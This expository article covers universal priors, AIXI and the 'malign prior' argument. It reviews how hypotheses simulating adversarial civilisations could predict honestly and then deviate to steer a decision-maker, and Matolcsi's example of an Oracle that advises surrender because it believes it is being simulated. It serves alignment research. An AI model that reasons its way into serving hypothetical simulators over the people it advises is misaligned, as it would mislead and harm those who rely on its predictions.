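# Can adversarial hypotheses exploit the probability that a universal prior leaves unassigned?

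## Universal priors and their missing probability

A universal prior assigns probabilities to data before any data arrive. It gives some weight to every explanation that a computer program could express, with less weight for longer programs. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it mathematically rigorous around 1970. Theorists of induction and artificial intelligence have since used it as a model of ideal learning, in which a predictor starts from very weak assumptions and still ends up close to the truth on any data that a computable process generates.

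A universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one, because some of the programs it includes stop producing output and their share of the probability is not assigned to any symbol. Some researchers have argued that the prior also includes programs that simulate worlds whose intelligent inhabitants predict the data correctly to gain influence over whoever relies on the predictions. Could these programs exploit the unassigned probability?

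### Prediction by weighted programs

Someone sees the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16 and wants the next term. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, sets out the universal answer to all problems of this kind. Take a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can imitate any other, and feed it random bits, one fair coin flip each, as its program. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. A particular program p of ℓ(p) bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so

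$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the star means that the output may continue in any way after x. The predicted probability that symbol a follows x is M(xa)/M(x). Programs whose output conflicts with the data drop out of the sum, and the survivors keep their relative weights.

Program length also supplies the measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print it:

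$$K(x) = \min_p\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A string of a million ones has a small K, since a short program prints it. A typical record of a million coin flips has a K of about a million, since no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. No algorithm computes K for every string. A search can find shorter programs, but it cannot in general confirm that it has found the shortest.

Much of the theory works with a second form of the prior, in which each hypothesis ν may itself be probabilistic (a biased coin, for instance):

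$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Here ν(x) is the probability that hypothesis ν assigns to data beginning with x, and K(ν) is the complexity of ν. A hypothesis whose shortest description is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Hutter notes that the two forms agree up to a multiplicative constant. Learning is ordinary Bayesian updating. After the data x, hypothesis ν has a share $2^{-K(\nu)}\nu(x)/\xi(x)$ of the total weight. Two hypotheses that have assigned the same probability to all the data so far therefore keep their starting ratio of weights, however much data has come in.

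The sum runs over all "lower semicomputable semimeasures". A hypothesis is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can approximate its probabilities from below with ever-better estimates, though the algorithm may not be able to determine how close they are. Because the hypotheses are semimeasures, they can leave some probability unassigned.

### Where the probability goes missing

An ordinary probability measure divides the probability of a string exactly among its continuations. For binary data, ν(x) = ν(x0) + ν(x1). A semimeasure may hand on less than it received:

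$$\nu(x) \ge \sum_{a} \nu(xa)$$

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the difference as

$$L_\nu(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_{a} \nu(xa)$$

and call it the semimeasure loss. A plainer name is missing mass. Dividing it by ν(x) gives the missing mass as a share of the belief still in play once x has happened, which is the figure that matters to someone standing at x and deciding what to do.

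The cause is mundane. Imagine a program that prints 0110 and then halts, or enters a loop in which it computes for ever and prints nothing. This program counts towards M(0110). It counts towards neither M(01100) nor M(01101), so its weight disappears at the fifth symbol. A mixture inherits the losses of its members in proportion to their weights, as the definition of L shows directly:

$$L_\xi(x) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,L_\nu(x)$$

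For example, a mixture might contain two hypotheses, one with weight 3/4 that prints 1 forever and one with weight 1/4 that prints a single 1 and stops. After the first 1, the mixture predicts another 1 with probability 3/4 and a 0 with probability zero, so the remaining 1/4 is missing. A second 1 would rule out the hypothesis that stops, and no probability would be missing from then on.

Wyeth and Hutter give a still simpler example, a single leaky hypothesis over binary strings that assigns probability 1 to the empty string and $2^{-\ell-1}$ to every string of length ℓ greater than zero. The strings 0 and 1 therefore get 1/4 each, or 1/2 in total, so half the probability is lost at the first symbol. The four strings of length two get 1/8 each, again 1/2 in total, so no more is lost at the second symbol or any later one. The hypothesis behaves like a process that produces nothing with probability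 1/2 and otherwise produces an endless sequence of fair coin flips. After the first symbol, it therefore gives probability 1/2 to each possible next symbol.

A user can interpret the missing half as the probability that the sequence, or the agent watching it, ends. It can also be interpreted as ignorance, in which case the true chance of a 0 could lie anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. A third option is to normalise, which rescales the two predictions to 1/2 each. The mathematics does not determine which approach is right. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, mention the first interpretation and add that the use of semimeasures is "primarily a technical trick".

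The halting problem prevents us from excluding the leaky programs. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps may print on the next one. Wyeth and Hutter write that, as a result, no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability measures, so anyone who wants to approximate the mixture must include the leaky ones.

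Solomonoff considered a mixture over the computable probability measures only, which leaves no probability unassigned. But no algorithm can list the members of that class, and Hutter calls the resulting mixture "completely incomputable". Levin enlarged the class to the lower semicomputable semimeasures, which an algorithm can list. The mixture ξ over this larger class also belongs to it, so an algorithm can approximate ξ(x) from below, but ξ leaves some probability unassigned. A related construction, the "measure mixture", starts from M and removes every program that fails to print for ever. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, report that neither the measure mixture nor any of its variants is even limit computable, which means that no algorithm produces a series of guesses that settles on the right values.

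### The convergence guarantee

People put up with incomputability and leaks because the prior comes with a strong guarantee about its errors. Suppose that a computable probability measure μ generates the data, and let $s_t$ be the squared distance between the predicted and the true probabilities for the symbol at time t. Then, as Hutter derives,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}[s_t] \le K(\mu)\ln 2$$

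where E averages over the data that μ might produce. The total expected error over an infinite future is finite, and it is small when the source is simple. A source with a 100-bit description allows a total of about 69.

The mixture ξ is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as its term for μ, which means $\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ for every x. This property, called dominance, keeps ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) at or below K(μ) ln 2 however long x is. The same logarithm is a sum over time steps, because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before. On average, each step's term is at least $s_t$, so adding the steps gives the bound.

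When the source emits one fixed sequence, a counting argument limits how often the predictor can give the true next symbol a probability of one half or less. Each time it does, the probability ξ assigns to the string so far at least halves. That probability starts no higher than 1 and never falls below $2^{-K}$, where K is the complexity of the sequence, so this can happen at most K times. For a sequence with a 500-bit description, the limit is 500. Missing probability lowers the true symbol's probability just as a wrong prediction does, so a version of the same argument limits the total missing mass along the actual history.

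The guarantee has two limits. First, it holds with probability one, so it can have exceptions. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) constructs a random sequence on which some universal semimeasures never converge to the true probabilities. Second, and more important here, the bound caps the sum of the errors but doesn't restrict when they occur. A few of the 500 misses could come late, when the prediction matters a great deal.

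*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states dominance for every semimeasure in the class, with the constant $2^{-K}$ in each case. The inequality that protects the true source therefore also applies, with the same constant, to a leaky or malicious program of equal complexity.

### Dependence on the universal machine

All of these quantities depend on the machine U, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. The standard reply is that, by the invariance theorem, switching machines changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every string, because any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program. The bound on prediction errors therefore also changes by at most a constant.

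Hutter considers a constant of 100 reasonable, and maybe even $2^{30}$, but not $2^{500}$. He concedes that predictions for strings shorter than the typical constant can be arbitrary, and suggests first feeding the predictor our existing scientific knowledge, which makes the string long. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) is less satisfied, noting that the difference per symbol between two fixed machines fades as the data grow, but that for fixed data, a suitable choice of second machine can make the difference as large as one likes. Any claim about how much weight the prior gives to adversarial hypotheses has the same problem, because it concerns particular programs on a particular machine.

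The philosopher Sterkenburg goes further and denies that any prior or prediction method is truly universal. He starts from Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. No method can both be computable and eventually learn every computable pattern, though one might require both of a universal method. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives probability one half or less. A computer can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

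Levin's enlarged class contains a member that dominates all the others, but Sterkenburg objects that this does not escape Putnam's construction. Predictions are ratios, ξ(xa)/ξ(x), and these are only limit computable, even though ξ itself is semicomputable. If the class of admissible methods is widened again to include everything limit computable, Putnam's construction works again at the new level. Sterkenburg also asks why a user who is willing to accept an incomputable predictor should not take the mixture over computable measures, which at least gives genuine probabilities.

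The error bound still holds despite this criticism, because it never required the predictor to be computable. But the criticism weakens the claim that an ideal reasoner must have this prior, with its missing mass. If one is content with Solomonoff's mixture over computable measures, there is no missing mass to exploit, though adversarial hypotheses remain a worry.

### From prediction to action

A predictor only observes, so studying what a hypothesis could gain by manipulation requires a user who acts on the predictions. The standard model of such a user is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each time t, AIXI chooses an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the record of actions and percepts so far, and a policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action for every history.

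AIXI's hypotheses are environments, which are programs that take in the agent's actions and give probabilities for its percepts. AIXI mixes all the lower semicomputable environments with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ and follows the policy with the highest expected total reward under the mixture. Like a sequence predictor, an environment can leave some probability unassigned, but the amount can depend on the agent's action. After history h and action a, the missing share is one minus the sum of the probabilities that the environment gives to the possible next percepts. A hypothesis can therefore predict normally after one action and assign no probability to any percept after another, which a hypothesis about a passive sequence cannot do.

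The agent then needs a rule for valuing histories that break off. The usual one is the recursive value function, so called because it defines the value of a history through the next reward and the value of the longer history that follows. Wyeth and Hutter write it out as

$$V_\nu^\pi = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\ \sum_{h_{1:t}} \gamma_t\, r_t\, \nu^\pi(h_{1:t})$$

where $h_{1:t}$ is a history of t cycles, $\nu^\pi(h_{1:t})$ is its probability when policy π meets environment ν, and the discount factors $\gamma_t$ make later rewards count for less and have a finite sum. Each reward counts in proportion to the probability of reaching it. A history that ends after ten cycles contributes the rewards of those ten cycles and nothing afterwards.

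Their "perilous" environment illustrates the formula. Action 1 always pays a reward of 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the environment has a probability of 1/2 of terminating before it pays. With $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. Always choosing action 2 would be worth 2 if it were safe. With the risk, the first reward contributes 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, the second contributes 1/8, and the whole series sums to 2/3, so the agent does better with the smaller, safer reward.

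Hutter's original definition for an unlimited future instead counted rewards only along histories that never end, so an agent whose history ended lost credit even for rewards it had already earned. Leike and Hutter, in their paper on computability, show the effect with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a tiny reward ε, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent using the older definition prefers the second action, although the first yields more total reward, while an agent using the recursive definition prefers the first. The two definitions can disagree only when some environment leaks probability.

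The recursive rule assigns zero future reward to the missing probability. When rewards run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in this literature, zero is also the lowest reward any environment can give. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its own chance of dying, and proves several theorems about how such an agent behaves.

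AIXI is also more sensitive to the choice of machine than a pure predictor is. No invariance theorem is known for AIXI, and Leike and Hutter prove that none can exist without further restrictions on the machine. Their "dogmatic prior" is a legitimate universal mixture that gives heavy weight to one extra environment, which behaves normally while the agent follows some chosen computable policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. AIXI then follows the policy as long as its expected reward stays above a small threshold, and so never collects the evidence that would disprove the penalty. The error bound doesn't help because it covers only predictions along the history the agent actually experiences, not what would have followed other actions.

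### Weight and leverage

The dogmatic prior causes trouble because a theorist chose its machine to do so. Adversarial hypotheses are said to cause similar trouble on ordinary machines, even though nobody chose those machines to cause it. An adversarial hypothesis, often called "malign" in the literature, is a program that predicts well until deviating would steer the user's decision. An honest hypothesis models the source of the data without aiming to influence anyone.

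How much weight adversarial hypotheses have relative to honest ones when a decision is made depends on the lengths of the programs and on how well each has predicted so far. It has little to do with the missing probability, and the same question arises for a mixture of proper probability measures, which leaves no probability unassigned.

A separate question, about leverage, is whether an adversarial hypothesis of a given weight can move the user's choice further by assigning no probability to what follows a disfavoured action than by openly predicting something bad. A hypothesis that holds a millionth of the weight at some history can remove at most a millionth of the predicted probability there. The effect on the decision depends on whether the user treats the gap as death, treats it as ignorance, or rescales the remaining probabilities to remove it. So someone could believe that adversarial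 hypotheses dominate the prior and still think the missing probability is useless to them, or could think they are rare and worry that it gives them more influence than their weight suggests. Published theorems cover parts of the question about leverage, but none seems to settle it, and an answer has to combine those theorems with new calculations.

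## The case that adversarial hypotheses dominate the prior

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that anyone who used a universal prior to make an important decision would probably get predictions shaped mostly by agents in simulated worlds. He supported this with rough estimates rather than a proof. The debate since then has mostly taken place in online posts and comments. GreaterWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts on variations of the argument, written between 2018 and 2025.

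### What an honest hypothesis has to specify

In Christiano's example, the user records a sequence of bits from a camera and uses the prior to predict the next ones. An honest hypothesis for this sequence contains laws of physics, a starting state for the universe and an output channel, which is the rule that turns part of the simulated universe into predicted bits. The output channel is likely to be long because it has to find one camera on one planet, follow it through space and convert the state of its electronics into zeros and ones, and nothing in the laws of physics singles that camera out. Picking one planet from a billion billion takes about 60 bits, and locating the camera on that planet takes more.

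Running time has no effect on a program's weight, so the shortest program for a task may work very indirectly. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) illustrates this with an invented programming language, python^10, which requires every character of code to be typed ten times, except for text inside quotation marks. The language keeps Python's "exec" command, which runs quoted text as ordinary Python. For almost any task, the shortest python^10 program therefore types "exec" with each character repeated ten times and puts the rest in quotation marks as plain Python. If python^10 had a safety feature that plain Python lacked, its shortest programs would mostly bypass it.

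Xu then lists four ways to predict what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning, which may be easier to describe than the Earth. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. If the simulating universe has simpler laws than ours and its inhabitants have some reason to single out this person, the fourth program may be the shortest.

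### From simple physics to a motive

Christiano first argues that a very short program can simulate a world in which agents evolve. He guesses that Turing machines with only two to four states can support rich physics. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each tick according to how many of their neighbours are on. The rules are simple, yet patterns in the grid can carry out any computation. The argument is that, given enough space and time, agents with goals will evolve somewhere in such a world, and the successful ones will spread until they control much of it.

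These agents study physics and discover that a short program describes their world. From this they can infer that their behaviour has a noticeable effect on a universal prior. The prior of a user in another universe includes, by definition, a program that computes what the agents do, so the user's predictions depend on their choices even though no signal passes between them. A civilisation that cares about events in other universes therefore has a reason to influence those predictions. A user who asks which program to write and run next would be an especially attractive target, because the agents could answer with a program that recreates them in the user's universe.

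Christiano accepts that agents might not reason like this. If only a small fraction did, the weight of adversarial hypotheses would shrink accordingly, and if none did, the argument would fail.

### Controlling the output channel

The agents can't tell which output channel connects their world to somebody's predictions. Many programs simulate the same world but use different channels. One reads a particular cell every thousand ticks, another reports whether some pattern is present in a region, and another reports whether the total number of live cells is odd. Christiano's agents work out which channels are shortest to specify and try to control as many of those as they can. They might repeat their message in a vast number of places, encode it in the highest-energy events their physics allows, or fix the value of a single cell over a series of ticks.

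Agents in a simulated world will miss most of its output channels. Christiano replies that hardly any output rules read a particular camera on Earth either, and the people who built the camera weren't trying to make it easy for a short program to find. Timing raises a similar worry. Many simple channels start producing output long before any agents evolve, so the agents can use only rules that start late or wait for a trigger pattern. Christiano answers that a rule that reads the camera also has to wait until somebody builds it. Critics dispute whether the inhabitants of a simulated world could learn enough about its output rule to influence it deliberately.

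The type of channel also determines whether the agents can make use of missing probability. If the output rule reads one cell every thousand ticks, the agents can choose each symbol but can't stop the output. If the rule prints only when a trigger pattern appears, they can stop the output, and once they have stopped it for good, the program's whole share of the probability goes missing.

### Why nobody has to program the deviation

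An adversarial hypothesis has to predict well at first, or the data will eliminate it. If it is a hand-written program, it must be longer than the honest hypothesis, since it needs everything the honest one contains plus an instruction to deviate. An instruction to copy the honest program until step N and then deviate has to include N, which takes about 30 bits for a typical number near a billion. Those 30 bits divide the program's weight by about a billion.

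Xu replies that the deviation doesn't have to be in the code. The program contains only physics, a starting state and an output channel. Its inhabitants decide for themselves to predict accurately until an important decision comes up, and they work out when that will be. Their calculations may take longer than our universe has existed, but this doesn't reduce the program's weight. Dishonest inhabitants don't make the program longer either. Christiano expects some civilisations to predict accurately for ever, and most to deviate eventually, giving up weight in exchange for influence.

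Patience is free as well. Agents who predict as well as the honest hypothesis for a million steps lose no weight relative to it.

### The anthropic update

To predict accurately, the agents have to know whose data they are predicting. *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) quotes Christiano's plan for working this out. In this plan, the agents look across the universes they care about for places where someone is using a universal prior to make important decisions, and they favour places where the version in use gives a lot of weight to the agents' own universe. They then pick one of these at random, in proportion to its importance and their leverage there, and send the data they expect the user to see. nostalgebraist doubts that agents in a computable world could reason well enough about an incomputable prior to carry out the plan.

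The agents gain by concentrating in this way because their weight depends on the user's choice of universal machine. They have almost no influence over users whose machine makes the agents' world complicated, so they lose almost nothing by predicting badly for those users. The agents reason that if their efforts matter to anyone, it is probably to a user whose prior favours the agents' world. This reasoning is known in the literature as the anthropic update.

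The agents can use their own physics to identify those users. Christiano later illustrated this with a civilisation that discovers that a 22-state Turing machine describes its entire physics. If perhaps one civilisation in a million bases its theory of computation on something like Turing machines, the discovery is evidence that the relevant users belong to that minority.

Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that favours a given civilisation, and that about one decision in a thousand is important enough to be worth influencing. On these figures, agents who ignore all other universes and decisions can raise the probability they give each remaining target by a factor of a billion to a trillion. This increases their weight as much as making their program 30 to 40 bits shorter.

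Christiano also has a more general reason to expect the strategy to succeed. Let q be the distribution of the data that users actually feed into important decisions, with the more important decisions counting for more. For any hypothesis ν, and for strings x of any fixed length,

$$\sum_x q(x)\log_2 q(x) \;\ge\; \sum_x q(x)\log_2 \nu(x)$$

No hypothesis predicts data drawn from q better, on average, than q itself. Agents who reproduce q can therefore expect to gain weight relative to every rival as the data accumulate, or at least not lose any.

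But that average covers all the important users together. For one particular camera, an honest hypothesis that identifies the camera exactly will do better than q, which spreads its probability over every target. The agents' program has to be short enough to make up the difference. Suppose that they divide their effort equally among T targets and that they make the attempt at all with probability w. If they otherwise predict as well as the honest hypothesis, they outweigh it roughly when

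$$\ell_A + \log_2 T + \log_2 \frac{1}{w} \;<\; \ell_H$$

where $\ell_A$ is the length of the program for the agents' world and the channel they control, and $\ell_H$ is the length of the honest program. With a billion targets and a 1% chance of an attempt, the agents' program has to be about 37 bits shorter than the honest one.

A program could also make the anthropic update without simulating any agents. It would directly describe the data that people feed into a universal prior when a lot is at stake, and would contain nobody with a motive to deviate. Christiano expects such a program to be longer than the agents' program, because it would have to describe the prior in the prior's own programming language. He argues that even for a simple machine, this description takes far more bits than the simplest worlds that machine can run. The agents' program doesn't need to include the description,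 because the agents infer the machine from their physics. Much of the dispute between Christiano and his critics is about whether this actually makes the agents' program shorter.

### How much weight the agents have

Christiano finds it plausible that worlds run by such agents make up more than a millionth, or more than a billionth, of the prior, excluding programs that do nothing interesting. (Xu gives the same range for a different quantity, how many universes use a favourable machine.) A weight of a millionth to a billionth corresponds to a program of 20 to 30 bits. An honest description of a particular camera would almost certainly need more bits than that, so if the estimate is right, the agents start with an advantage that lets them divide their effort among many targets.

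Xu instead counts bytes for a single world. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the shortest, since agents can concentrate on users whose machine makes their world simple. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might fit in an 8-by-8 box of cells, adding 8 bytes, and a rule for reading one cell at long intervals might take 2. The total is about 16 bytes, which Xu widens to a range of 10 to 1,000. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate, because Xu's evidence concerns behavior much simpler than intelligence: some patterns of 10 or 12 cells grow forever or copy themselves, in the Game of Life or a close variant.

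Sixteen bytes is 128 bits, so a program of that length has a starting weight of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, far less than a billionth. The two estimates don't strictly contradict each other, because Christiano's covers all worlds with agents and excludes trivial programs. But they differ by about a hundred bits, which is a good reason not to rely on either.

The other side of Xu's comparison is the data that the user feeds in. Before a user makes an important decision with the prior, the data will have revealed that the user exists, that they are using a universal prior on a particular machine, and that the decision is important. Xu puts this at a million bytes or more and concludes that any program still in contention must be at least that long. A world with agents would take up a tiny part of such a program, and the rest could specify whatever makes the agents care about this decision. Xu admits to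 some "cart-horse issues" here. The comparison also doesn't show whether adversarial or honest programs get more weight, because an honest program has the same million bytes available and only the difference in length affects the relative weights.

Christiano argues more convincingly that adversarial hypotheses can dominate even if the agents are unlikely to try to manipulate the prior. If a civilisation has a 1% chance of trying, its weight falls by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits. Suppose that adversarial hypotheses would otherwise have 1,000 times the weight of the honest one, or 99.9% of the total. Halving their weight would leave them with 99.8%, and dividing it by 100 would leave them with 91%. The reduction matters little here only because they start with so much more weight. If the two sides started with equal weight, the same 1% chance would leave the adversarial hypotheses with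 about 1% of the total.

Agents from different worlds will also want different things, so their efforts might cancel out. If they foresaw this, they might not try. Xu replies that weight falls so steeply with program length that a single simple world may have most of the influence over any one decision. If a hundred worlds were evenly matched, each could try with 1% probability, or they could agree on a common aim.

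### Real and simulated copies of a world

In 2018, Vlad Mikulik reduced the argument to a premise and a conclusion. The premise is that for some strings, it takes fewer bits to specify a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to predict the string than to specify the string's "intended generator", such as our universe together with the location of the camera. The conclusion is that the program containing the reasoner dominates the prior probability of those strings. This version claims only that such strings exist, which Mikulik finds very plausible, though he doubts that it applies to most strings. He treats Christiano's evolved civilisations as one way to support the premise. He says that, if they work as described, they also establish the stronger claim that a false continuation of the camera's data could be about as probable as the true one.

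Mikulik's conclusion doesn't follow from the lengths of two programs alone. A shorter program outweighs any single longer one, but a large family of longer programs can outweigh it in total. Wei Dai addressed this in a comment on *Responses to ~all criticisms of AIXI* (Wyeth, January 2025), using Wyeth's names for the two universes. Predictoria is where the user lives, and Adversaria is home to a civilisation that wants to influence the user. Assume for simplicity that both have the same laws of physics, P, and differ only in their starting conditions, S. Adversaria's civilisation builds a trillion full-scale replicas of Predictoria and fits them with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. The program lengths for the real planet and for one replica are then roughly

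$$\text{real:}\quad K(P) + K(S_{\text{Pred}} \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the planet} \mid \ldots)$$

$$\text{replica:}\quad K(P) + K(S_{\text{Adv}} \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the replica} \mid \ldots)$$

where a vertical bar means "given". The first terms are identical. The second terms should be similar, because Adversaria's civilisation and its nanobots develop out of its starting conditions under ordinary physics, so the program doesn't need to describe them. If the pointers are also about equally long, each replica has about the same weight as the real planet, and a trillion of them easily outweigh it.

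The comparison holds only if civilisations that reach Predictoria's level fairly often go on to build such replicas. Otherwise, worlds like Adversaria would have too little total weight. Wei Dai thinks the number of replicas would more than make up for the civilisations that never build any. The pointers seem to be a more serious difficulty, because all the pointers into a single universe share a total weight of at most one, so a trillion replicas can't all have short pointers. Building more replicas helps only to the extent that it increases the share of short pointers that lead to replicas.

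Wei Dai adds that the hypothesis that the user is a replica need not lose probability as the user observes normal physics. The simulators can shut down a replica soon after intervening in it and start a new one from the user's current, undisturbed state. A user who reasoned this way would expect constant departures from normal physics, in directions that depend on what the simulators want.

### The agent's own point of view

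The universal prior was supposed to favour the simplest explanation of the data, so it seems odd that an explanation containing a second universe could win. In a review posted under Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, traces the problem to hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations and actions. She calls an agent that reasons with them "cartesian", after Descartes, who treated the mind as separate from the physical world. Such an agent's hypotheses must describe the universe and also include a "bridge rule", which specifies where in the universe the agent is and how the physical events there become its observations.

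Honest hypotheses need a long bridge rule because the agent occupies an unremarkable spot in a large universe. Simulators can arrange for a short one by running the simulation around the agent's point of view and storing its observations in the simplest physical quantities they can control. Describing the simulators' universe adds some length to the hypothesis, but the shorter bridge rule may save more.

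Kosoy illustrates this with a story about a being who wakes without memories in a chalk circle, summoned by seven wizards to save their world. It soon understands that world's physics better than any local scholar, and nothing in the physics suggests a simulation. But it can't explain why it is the summoned being and not one of the wizards, a milkmaid or a clump of seawater. It concludes that simulators would have had a reason to single out its point of view, so it serves the simulators and forgets the wizards. The agent has learned the physics correctly. Its mistake comes from trying to explain why its observations are these ones, which a cartesian agent has to do because its hypotheses must predict its own observations. As a defence, Kosoy proposes getting rid of the cartesian viewpoint.

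Wyeth at first thought the argument was weak. In the January post, he wrote that the hypothesis of being simulated by Adversaria seemed only to add complexity to the physics that Predictoria's inhabitants would otherwise infer, unless it helped explain something they observed. He also complained that nobody had proved any theorems. His doubts reflected an intuition that the universal prior assigns the right probabilities. On this view, if it gives a high probability to our being in a simulation, we should too, and it would be wrong to call that correct belief the result of an attack.

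Wyeth changed his mind after conversations at a conference with several researchers, including Kosoy and especially Sam Eisenstat. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (April 2025), he explains that the prior has no bias towards hypotheses in which a computer is doing the predicting. Under the prior, the data might just as well come from inside a star or a random dust cloud. We know that any predictor of our universe is part of it, but the prior does not include this knowledge, so an honest hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a decision-maker. Adversaria's civilisation simulates only decision-makers, because nobody else is worth influencing, so its hypothesis needs few of those extra bits.

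This meets Wyeth's January objection, since the simulation hypothesis now explains something. The remaining step is to compare the length of Adversaria's physics with the length of the pointer to the user's planet and predictor. Wyeth isn't sure which is longer, but he thinks the pointer can't be much longer than the physics. Intelligent life pervades Adversaria, so describing intelligence need not take much more length than describing Adversaria's physics, and once a program has specified intelligence, intelligent users are easy to point to. Any advantage Adversaria has is therefore small.

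Wyeth likens the argument to one for intelligent design: it's surprising to be a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you. He had expected Solomonoff induction to reject this kind of reasoning as needlessly complicated, but now believes that induction gives it more weight than we might. He now claims only that the argument has no obvious logical flaw. He still lists many obstacles for Adversaria and guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. In a note added to the January post, he calls the argument a needlessly complicated example of how bad priors can prevent exploration, which is also the problem with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.

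### The argument without Solomonoff induction

Kosoy's review says that the problem doesn't depend much on the details of Solomonoff induction. It requires a preference for simple explanations, a Cartesian viewpoint, and enough reasoning power to work out what kinds of civilisation exist in simple universes and what those civilisations want. It could therefore also arise for priors that penalise slow programs, and for neural networks.

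David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, drops the prior from the main argument. In his example, humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Aliens are demanding territory, and the government asks how likely the president is to approve of the outcome ten years later if humanity fights or if it gives in. On an ordinary calculation, humanity would win the war and the president would be pleased. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at a moment like this takes few resources, that some civilisation may have run millions of such simulations, and that it is therefore probably in one. It also calculates that the average simulator has values closer to the aliens' than to ours. Such a simulator would show the Oracle a satisfied president if it recommended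 giving in and a dissatisfied one if it recommended war. The Oracle therefore predicts that the president is more likely to approve if humanity gives in, and the real government follows its advice.

Matolcsi blames two mistakes. First, the Oracle's probability of being in a simulation differs from that of the people it advises, because a simulation that uses little compute may contain only the Oracle. Second, the government asked for probabilities when it needed expected values. A decision made in the real universe may determine what happens to many planets, while in a small simulation it affects very little, so the real case should dominate the choice even if it is improbable. Matolcsi thinks the second mistake did more harm, and a perfectly calibrated predictor wouldn't have prevented it.

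In this account, Solomonoff's prior is needed only if the universe is infinite, because there would then be infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, and the Oracle would need a way to weigh them to judge which was more likely. Solomonoff's prior weighs them by description length. Instead of simulators with enormous computing power, the argument then requires simulators in a universe with a short description, and instead of a million simulations, perhaps a single one in an easily described place. Matolcsi sees no other difference between the two versions. The Oracle's reasoning doesn't depend on unassigned probability, and simulators could influence it in the same way if its probabilities summed to exactly one.

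## The case that adversarial hypotheses carry little weight

Christiano's critics mostly accept that a universal prior includes programs whose inhabitants want to manipulate somebody. They doubt that the inhabitants could do it well enough, or would try often enough, for these programs to hold much of the prior's weight. They argue as informally as he does, mostly by pointing to extra bits that an adversarial hypothesis needs. Such an objection succeeds only if the honest alternatives don't need a similar number of extra bits.

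### Guessing the output rule

In 2021, Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, argued that agents in a simulated world can't know how their world produces output. He modelled each hypothesis as a Turing machine that reads random bits from an input tape, computes on work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape. The simulated world and its inhabitants exist on the work tapes. The machine never reads the output tape, so nothing on that tape affects the world. The inhabitants therefore can't discover by experiment what the machine has written or what would make it write a 1, however good their physics becomes.

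Cohen illustrated the problem with a machine that has ten internal states and reads one binary symbol from each of three tapes. That makes 10 × 2³ = 80 situations, and in each one the machine may write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. Agents who knew all the machine's other rules would still face

$$3^{80} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{38}$$

equally likely output tables, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. If they act on a guess, it is right with probability $3^{-80}$. Intelligence doesn't improve the odds, because no evidence favours one table over another. Agents who build a beacon in some conspicuous place are assuming that whatever matters most to the workings of their world also matters to its output, and in Cohen's model the two are independent.

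The model is also symmetric: for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine writes a 0 there. An inhabitant who only wanted the next output bit to be a 1 would have no reason to prefer one action over another. Christiano replied that manipulators know the data x that the user has seen, and want the prior to favour x1 (x followed by 1) over x0 (x followed by 0). Suppose they send the whole string x1 as bursts of light, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A machine that reads the code correctly outputs x1, while one that swaps the frequencies reverses every bit, contradicts the data from the first symbol and drops out of the mixture. The agents lose one bit of weight because of the wrong reading, but it adds no weight to x0.

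Cohen conceded that inhabitants who write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world make that string more likely to appear in the output, so they aren't completely ignorant. But he still thought their control would be extremely weak and imprecise.

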